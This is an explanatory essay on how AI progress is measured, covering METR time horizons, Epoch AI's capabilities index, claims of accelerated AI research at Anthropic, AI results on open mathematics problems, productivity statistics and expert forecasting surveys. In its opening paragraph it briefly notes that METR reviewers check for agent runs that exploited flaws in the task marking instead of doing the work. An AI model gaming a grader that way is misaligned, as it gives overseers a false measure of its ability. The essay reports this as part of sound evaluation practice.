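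METR uses self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. An AI agent, a language model with tools that let it run programs and work through many steps, then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the marking instead of doing the work.

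For each model, METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The curve runs from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones, and k sets how steeply it falls. METR picks the values of k and the horizon that best fit the model's results. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the formula gives 50 percent. METR also reports the horizon at 80 percent, which is much shorter. If k were 0.8, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a horizon of about 42 minutes at 80 percent.

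A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Those people are newcomers, and somebody who already knew the project would often be much quicker. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but it varies widely from task to task. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

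### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its test set and removed 15, many of which were confusing or easy to cheat on (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models.

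| Model | Release | Horizon on the 2025 tasks | Horizon on the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

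Estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newest rose, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the years since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the years since 2024. Progress since 2023 looked about a quarter faster, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

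The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated from these results that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and adjusts it to earn more rewards. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies would be using a large share of their computing for this method and could no longer increase that amount so quickly.

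The new task set was soon too easy as well. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR replaced the chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived. An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two horizons were measured on different sets of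 tasks.

In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. The times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The title overstates the length, since 27 hours is a little over three working days.

The November update also included tasks that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but METR rated those from the latest models "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier all models had been "clearly below the bar". In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are too few such tasks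 to estimate a doubling time.

### Doubts about the trend

Nathan Witkin, one of METR's harshest critics, thinks the chart shows almost nothing of substance. In *Against the METR graph*, he objected that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer has to be able to mark them, mistakes rarely have consequences, and nobody has to coordinate with anyone else. He also objected that METR had timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

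Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth, because the doubling time depends only on the ratio between horizons. If METR's testers were twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the chart under different assumptions about the human times. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

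If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this possible bias in the doubling time.

The guessed times for long tasks also seem to matter less than one might expect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that capping all tasks at eight hours lowered the 50 percent horizon by only 10 to 15 percent.

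Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer. METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. The chart is good evidence of very fast progress on well-specified software tasks, but progress on messier work could be slower.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

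Epoch AI covers more kinds of ability by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from the statistics of school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers and the examiners still want one scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chooses all of these so that the formula comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually achieved:

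expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

This is the chess rating formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model tested on only some of the benchmarks still gets a rating. The index can also add a new, harder benchmark and keep new ratings comparable with old ones, provided that some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so it can rank models more reliably than it can show how much better one is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes this argument about all capability measures.

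The index does show an acceleration. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the change at about April 2024, when the best score's annual gain rose from about 8 points to about 15. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, horizons would double every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and about every 4.3 months at 14. METR's own estimates of the doubling time are similar, at about seven months for the long-run trend and 3.6 months now. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on programming.

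In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI examined several measures and found an acceleration in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models specifically for these subjects, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. But it could have missed a change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

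The strongest claim of a recent acceleration concerns a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They calculated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought Anthropic's use of AI in its research probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026.

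Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

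The chart that Anthropic did allow METR to publish also has more than one possible explanation. The commentator Zvi, who finds the acceleration convincing, conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could explain the models Anthropic has released. Only the unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. The author and investor Ramez Naam noted in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could explain a large part of it by faster growth in spending and other inputs.

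OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its internal version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth more than Epoch AI's 14. A doubling of pace at one company is therefore not good evidence that the pace of AI as a whole has doubled. The 2024 acceleration has much more support, since it appears in both METR's and Epoch AI's data.

### Claims of a stall in 2024 and 2025

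Several well-informed people thought progress had stalled just when these measures were speeding up. In November 2024 the technology news site The Information, in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In August 2025, days after GPT-5 had disappointed many of its users, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

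Sutskever had a point about pre-training, since OpenAI followed the large GPT-4.5 with the smaller GPT-5. But results did not plateau when pre-training did, because reinforcement learning was beginning to produce gains.

GPT-5 was on METR's trend. It came out less than four months after o3, and on the original tasks its horizon was 138 minutes, compared with 94 for o3. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every seven months, the same as the average since 2019. On the January 2026 tasks, the gap between the two models implies a doubling in under five months. Three months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes on those newer tasks.

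People were probably disappointed partly because they compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old. GPT-4 had come almost three years after GPT-3, so its whole improvement arrived at once. By 2025 companies were releasing a better model every few months, so each step looked small even though the pace of progress had increased.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, praised METR's care in assembling its problems but called its measurement fundamentally flawed. He objected that it converts difficulty into human time and counts a model as able to do a task that it fails half the time. He also ridiculed a prediction then circulating online that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks of more than an hour. He was closer to the truth about the prediction. OpenAI's agents completed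 23 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46 percent by October.

### Open problems in mathematics

Famous unsolved problems can be used to measure progress without relying on a company's choice of test. Mathematicians posed them long before AI could attempt them, and a proof is either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and looked up when each had been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025.

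At the recent pace, 64 problems would be solved in a year. The average over the previous 34 years was less than one a year, so the rate has risen more than sixtyfold. The pace cannot last on this list, because at most 68 of its problems remain unsolved.

Counting mentions is a sensible way to rank problems without relying on anyone's taste, but it measures fame, and a problem can be famous because it is easy to state or because many other results depend on it. If the ranking includes recent papers, it may also favour problems that stayed open for decades and kept being mentioned over those that mathematicians solved in the 1990s and stopped discussing. That would understate the earlier rate, though only a very large bias could explain a sixtyfold difference.

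AI does not seem to rely more than humans do on refuting conjectures with a single counterexample. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Some of the solved problems were among the best known in mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

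Counts from longer lists of lesser problems need more care. On a website that collects questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) noted that some of these had been solved years before, and the change only recorded that someone had found or checked the old solution. Companies' own announcements leave out failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions, for under $2,000 each, to ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. djbinder's count avoids this omission because its list of problems is the same whether or not AI solves them.

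The count is one of the few measures that go back to 1992, during the supposed lull, but for most of that time it records the work of human mathematicians. Computers contributed occasionally. In 1996, for example, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that had defeated several well-known mathematicians. Isolated results like this are not enough to show how fast AI was improving in the 1990s. The count does show that AI had little effect on the best-known problems before 2026 and a very large one since.

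### Little sign in the economy

If AI can do several days of skilled work, it should eventually affect how much people produce. Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* describes a split between those who judge AI by market indicators because they see it as a normal technology and those who trust people in the industry and the capability charts.

Economic indicators have moved little. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before. This growth is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman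 crunches the layoff math*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

Slow adoption explains part of this. In the third quarter of 2026, 16 percent of American employees used AI at work every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. If AI made each of them 10 percent more productive and had no effect on anyone else, output per hour would rise by about 1.6 percent. Spread over three years, that gain would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary ups and downs.

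But adoption cannot be the whole explanation. More than 60 percent of firms in computing and publishing use AI. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies that see an effect on profit stayed flat while the models got much better. Profit is an imperfect measure, since a company whose competitors buy the same tool may have to pass its savings on to customers. The survey also counts how many companies notice any effect, so the result would not change if a company's gain went from small to large.

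**Poor measurement** has long been a serious explanation for why new technology doesn't show up in productivity figures. In 1987, at the start of the supposed lull, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up from the mid-1990s, several years after companies had bought the machines. Official statistics also miss some benefits, such as free advice from a chatbot outside working hours. But they missed free services before AI too, so poor measurement could hide a recent burst only if the amount missed had grown quickly in the last few years. None of these figures shows that it has.

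**Narrow ability** has the best direct evidence, because two AI companies have published how well their agents do their own employees' work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour ones. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's estimate of 27 hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the software that serves finished models to users.

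Naam compared the two kinds of measurement at 80 percent success. He calculated a horizon of about nine minutes for Google's own tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons projected from the capabilities index were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may be an error in the projection, since METR had not measured those models directly at that level. Another part comes from METR's use of newcomers, because an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even so, a company that needs work to be right 80 percent of the time can delegate much less of it to AI than one would expect from the METR chart.

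The OpenAI data also contain evidence of rapid progress. From March to October, success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. March's agents had completed only 23 percent of tasks half as long, so the task length at which agents succeed 23 percent of the time at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the comparison is rough. Naam found that task length grew much more slowly at 80 percent success. Agents seem to be improving quickly on long tasks that they sometimes complete, but more slowly in the reliability that businesses need.

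Unreliable work also costs time to check. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, assignments that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. At Anthropic, employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's measured progress had only doubled. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration in an informal poll. But when AI speeds up one part of a job, the parts it doesn't speed up come to take most of the time. If half of a project became 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, the whole project would be less than twice as fast:

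overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8

Most jobs involve far less programming than research at Anthropic does, so the same effect would be stronger in those jobs. Narrow ability and slow adoption together can therefore explain why large gains on METR's tasks have led to small gains in the economy. The burst in capability is real, but so far it is concentrated in work whose answers can be checked.

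### No common measure with the years before 2010

None of the capability indices covers a system from before 2010. METR's chart starts with GPT-2, released in 2019, and Epoch AI's index is built from the scores of recent language models. They can show that progress was faster in 2026 than in 2022, but not that it was faster than in 1995.

Extending METR's trend backwards does not help us judge earlier progress. The best models of early 2020 had time horizons of a few seconds. If horizons had also doubled every seven months before then, the best system of 2010 would have had a horizon of about 20 millionths of a second. That figure is meaningless because a person cannot do any task in that time. The chart also doesn't measure systems that did one thing well, such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but would have failed every task in METR's set.

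Testing new models on old benchmarks has the opposite problem. A model that makes almost no mistakes on a test from the 1990s is at the top of the scale, so its score no longer measures how much better it is. The belief that AI progressed more slowly before 2010 than it does now is therefore inferred from the growth in training compute, records for single tasks such as speech recognition, and the fact that no program of the 1990s could do most of what a language model can do. This is strong evidence that today's systems are far more capable and general, but weaker evidence about how fast earlier systems improved at the tasks they were built for. In chess, which has a reliable record from before and after 2010, that pace was steady.

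## Surveys: how fast researchers and the public thought AI was moving

Another way to judge the years before 2010 is to ask people who worked through them. Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked about 15 experienced researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. Their answers implied that human-level AI was centuries away. In 2016 a larger group of machine-learning researchers answered nearly the same question, and their answers implied that it was a few decades away.

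### Five to ten percent in twenty years

Hanson had been an AI researcher at Lockheed and then at NASA from 1985 to 1993. When he presented a paper on probability at the main international AI conference in 1991, someone in the audience asked how it could be AI if it used mathematics. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post that he kept updating until 2017, describes his return in 2012 to a conference on probability in AI. By then nobody questioned the mathematics. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 27 percent of its sentences true, and 8 percent both true and about something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good, given how hard the problem was.

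He guessed that over the previous twenty years AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human abilities, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. Looking back thirty years, he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks had been a big advance. A few others at the conference who had also been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed.

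Over the next five years Hanson asked the same question of senior researchers he met at talks and workshops. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, the ability to see how one situation resembles another. Murray Shanahan said 10 percent for knowledge representation. Answers for robotics, early vision and the analysis of large data sets were all 5 percent. Claire Cardie said 20 percent for language processing, and Aaron Dollar thought robots had come less than 1 percent of the way to grasping objects as people do.

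Two researchers, Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz, said that programs for satisfying a list of constraints had passed human level twenty years earlier and had kept improving. Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher at Google, said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, which lists all the answers in a table, could not convert Norvig's answer into a percentage. Hanson had asked about the distance to human ability, which was how Minsky had judged AI, but Norvig answered in terms of its usefulness, as Brooks had.

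Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier. He wanted to avoid the bias of looking back and picking out areas where progress was great. But if researchers solved an old problem by leaving its field and trying something else, an expert in the old field might not count the solution as progress.

Few of his respondents saw progress speeding up. AI Impacts' summary of the survey mentions only one, but its table shows four, along with three who saw no change and two who saw a slowdown. The rest didn't answer the question. The three who saw no change all responded in 2012, while the four who saw acceleration responded between 2014 and 2016. Three of those four said the acceleration had begun only in the last two to five years, which puts its start between about 2011 and 2013. The survey is tiny, but the shift in its answers roughly fits the usual account of when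 AI progress sped up.

Hanson may also have influenced the answers. He chose people he happened to meet and asked them in conversation. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that he might somehow inspire "modesty or agreement" in the people he talked to, since their answers matched his own.

### From a percentage to a date

Hanson used the answers to estimate when AI would reach human level. The method, fractional-progress extrapolation, assumes that the pace stays the same:

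years left = (years worked ÷ share of the way covered) − years worked

A field that covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years would need another 380 years at the same pace to cover the rest. At 10 percent, it would need 180 years, and at 20 percent, 80. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries.

The result depends heavily on assuming a constant pace. If the pace instead doubles every decade, a field that covered 5 percent in two decades covered about 1.7 percent in the first and 3.3 percent in the second. It will cover 6.7, 13.3, 26.7 and 53.3 percent in the next four decades. Those add up to 100 percent, slightly more than the 95 percent that remained, so the field covers the rest in just under 40 years.

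The two cases differ by more than three centuries, but they would have looked similar to someone looking back. In the doubling case, the second decade brought less than two percentage points more progress than the first, on a scale that nobody can measure precisely, so a researcher could easily have called the pace steady. Grace made the related suggestion that people may expect exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration.

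Critics of the method have compared it with estimating when an investment will reach a target. A dollar that grows by 10 percent a year takes about 217 years to become a billion dollars and only 24 more to become ten billion. Someone who assumed, at one billion, that the investment would keep gaining the same average number of dollars a year would expect the rest to take nearly 2,000 years.

AI research may have grown in this way, because the computing power behind it certainly did. The critics put the increase over the twenty years before Hanson's survey at about a thousandfold. An extrapolation that assumes business as usual has to assume that this growth continues. By their calculation, 372 more years of it would multiply the computing power available for one training run by about 10⁵³, far more than evolution could have needed to produce human intelligence. They concluded that the experts'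 percentages must rise much faster as computing power grows.

This is a good objection to the figure of several centuries, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong about the past. Computing power may not have been what held AI back, in which case its growth is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. The experts could also have been right that exponentially growing inputs brought only steady gains. Language models behave a little like this, since each tenfold increase in computing removes a similar fraction of the remaining prediction error.

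### The same question in 2016

AI Impacts included Hanson's question in a larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and estimated how far it had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from that starting point to software matching people at the area's tasks.

In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), Asya Bergal extrapolated from both surveys, counting from 2020. She used 107 of the 111 answers from 2016, leaving out those that put a field at or beyond human level.

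| Group | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

A 5 percent answer from 2012 implies 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020, leaving 372.

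In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, compared with 44 percent of those in Hanson's survey who gave a view. Most of the 2016 answers are weak evidence about the supposed lull, because they came from 69 newcomers who had started after 2006 and were comparing the start of the deep-learning era with the few years before it. But AI Impacts also found that most people in the more experienced groups reported acceleration. For someone who had started in 1996, that meant progress seemed faster from 2006 to 2016 than from 1996 to 2006. These answers are some of the most direct evidence that people in the field experienced the late 1990s and early 2000s as slower, although there are very few of them.

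The 2016 survey also helped explain a gap that Grace had pointed out the year before. Researchers asked directly when human-level AI would arrive typically said thirty or forty years, while other researchers' answers to Hanson's question about past progress implied centuries. Grace thought one reason could be that people are too optimistic when they predict their own project's end date and more realistic when they look at past progress. In 2016 the same people answered both questions, and both medians were 40 years from the date of the survey. The gap therefore probably came more from who answered than from the kind of question. AI Impacts notes that other ways of asking for the date gave less consistent results.

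### Why veterans and newcomers disagreed

When AI Impacts contacted Hanson in February 2020, he said he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field, and asked whether the 2016 answers could be limited in the same way. Only eight people qualified, and their median was 142 years, almost four times the figure for the whole survey. Using their answers narrows the gap between the two surveys from about tenfold to less than threefold. The median of eight answers falls between the fourth and fifth, so one or two different replies could have moved it by decades.

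One explanation is that the veterans' average included slow years, while newcomers had seen only fast ones. The reports of acceleration support this, but it cannot easily explain the whole difference. A median of 142 years from 2020 implies that the field covered 12 percent of the way in the twenty years to 2016. The newcomers' 24 years implies that it covered about 15 percent in five years, if five years was typical for them. Both cannot be true, because the field would have made more progress in the last five years than in the last twenty. If the typical newcomer had been there for only three years, the share falls to about 10 percent, but nearly all the progress of two decades would still have happened in those three years.

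So either the newcomers were too impressed by recent results, the veterans undervalued them, or the two groups worked on different things. AI Impacts raises the first possibility. People who join a field during a burst of success may overrate the results that attracted them. But veterans who have seen many promising methods fail may be slow to notice one that works.

Differences between subfields probably explain much of the remaining gap between the veterans of 2016 and Hanson's respondents. The 2016 survey covered only machine-learning researchers, whose part of AI had just taken off, and none of them named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, which Hanson's list included. Hanson's list also contains several answers from 2012, before most of the gains from deep learning. Cardie's 20 percent for language implies 80 more years, which is much closer to the 2016 answers than Mitchell's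 5 percent.

The survey's breakdown by subfield is hard to interpret. The answers of people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years, and those of people who named something narrower implied 44. One would expect the longer estimate for the whole field, because it can reach human level only once all its parts have. AI Impacts also reports 69 and 70 people in the two groups, a total of 139, but it used only 107 answers, so there is probably an error in the counts.

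About ten years after Hanson began, critics went back to his oldest answers. One of them gave a language model of the time ten of the letter puzzles used to study analogy, in which the solver changes one string of letters the way another was changed. The model got nine right, in a field that Mitchell had said moved 5 percent in twenty years. The critic thought that language had clearly moved much more than another 20 percent in the ten years since Cardie's answer, and that robotic grasping had probably moved more than 10 percent of the way, after less than 1 percent in the twenty years before 2014.

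This was a quick check by someone who already thought the method was poor. The critic could not judge some answers, including those on knowledge representation and computer-assisted training, and the answer on early vision may have been about understanding human eyesight rather than building machines that see. Still, the letter puzzles are a fair test, because Mitchell had worked on them for decades. The results show that her field did not keep the constant pace that the extrapolation assumed. They do not contradict her answer about 1992 to 2012, which a sudden gain after 2012 would make more plausible.

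### Surveys of researchers since 2019

Larger surveys since then have mostly asked researchers to forecast dates. They define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they estimate the year by which researchers collectively see a 50% chance of reaching it.

In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for human-level AI was 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers, mostly in autumn 2019, and got 2060, using a slightly easier definition that required almost all economically relevant tasks. It also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016, and could match the answers of 49 of them. Despite three years of rapid progress, their date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could be chance in such a small group.

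Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones. The expected date for an AI-written bestseller was about 25 years earlier, and the date for proving theorems publishable in leading mathematics journals was about 12 years earlier. Respondents seem to have noticed that AI was getting better at particular tasks without concluding that human-level AI was closer.

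In a 2022 survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was still 2060. It had moved by only one year since 2016, while training compute had grown more than six-thousandfold at the rate Sevilla and colleagues measured. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 that gave a date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys. Researchers' sense of the pace therefore changed much more abruptly than the computing behind it. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

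The date also depends on wording. In 2023, half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and half gave the chance of it within set numbers of years. The first group's answers put it 17 years away and the second group's 34. When the survey asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116, almost seventy years later, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, which was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The thirteen-year shift in one year is meaningful because the question stayed the same, but the date itself could be decades too early or too late.

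When the 2023 survey repeated the question about pace, most respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. The median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so the answers roughly compare 2018 to early 2021 with the two and a half years that followed. They suggest that progress sped up during the boom, but cannot show whether it was faster than in the 1990s, because few respondents had been working then.

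Grace and colleagues also asked what had driven progress. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding or better algorithms. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and halving effort or algorithmic progress least. But the five estimates were fairly close, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the popular view that cheap computing was the dominant cause. Many people answered either 0 or 100 percent, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

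### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

With one-off surveys, it is hard to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people have answered. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a three-year panel in November 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

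By spring 2026 the panel expected more from AI than it had nine months earlier. Members rated its likely importance by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The same people answered the same question both times, so changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the shift.

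The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. That is slower than METR's January data had suggested for horizons at 50 percent success. The median expert thought an eight-hour horizon was as likely as not by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes little more than one doubling, and the experts allowed three years or more for it, so they seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what the experts had expected for December.

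The experts on the panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, and the superforecasters gave 2047. It was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional better than 90 percent of their peers in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date assumes that such a system arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the year by which it has an even chance of arriving is probably closer to 2057. That is about ten years later than the date in the 2023 survey, even though that survey also required machines to do physical tasks.

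The panel's most quoted early result came from a question that offered three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load some dishwashers. Respondents could not choose a scenario in which AI stagnated. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this would make people think of substantial progress as the minimum.

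The second problem was that the institute reported respondents' answers as probabilities, when respondents had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who is 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30 percent, as one who is 51 percent sure. Likewise, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

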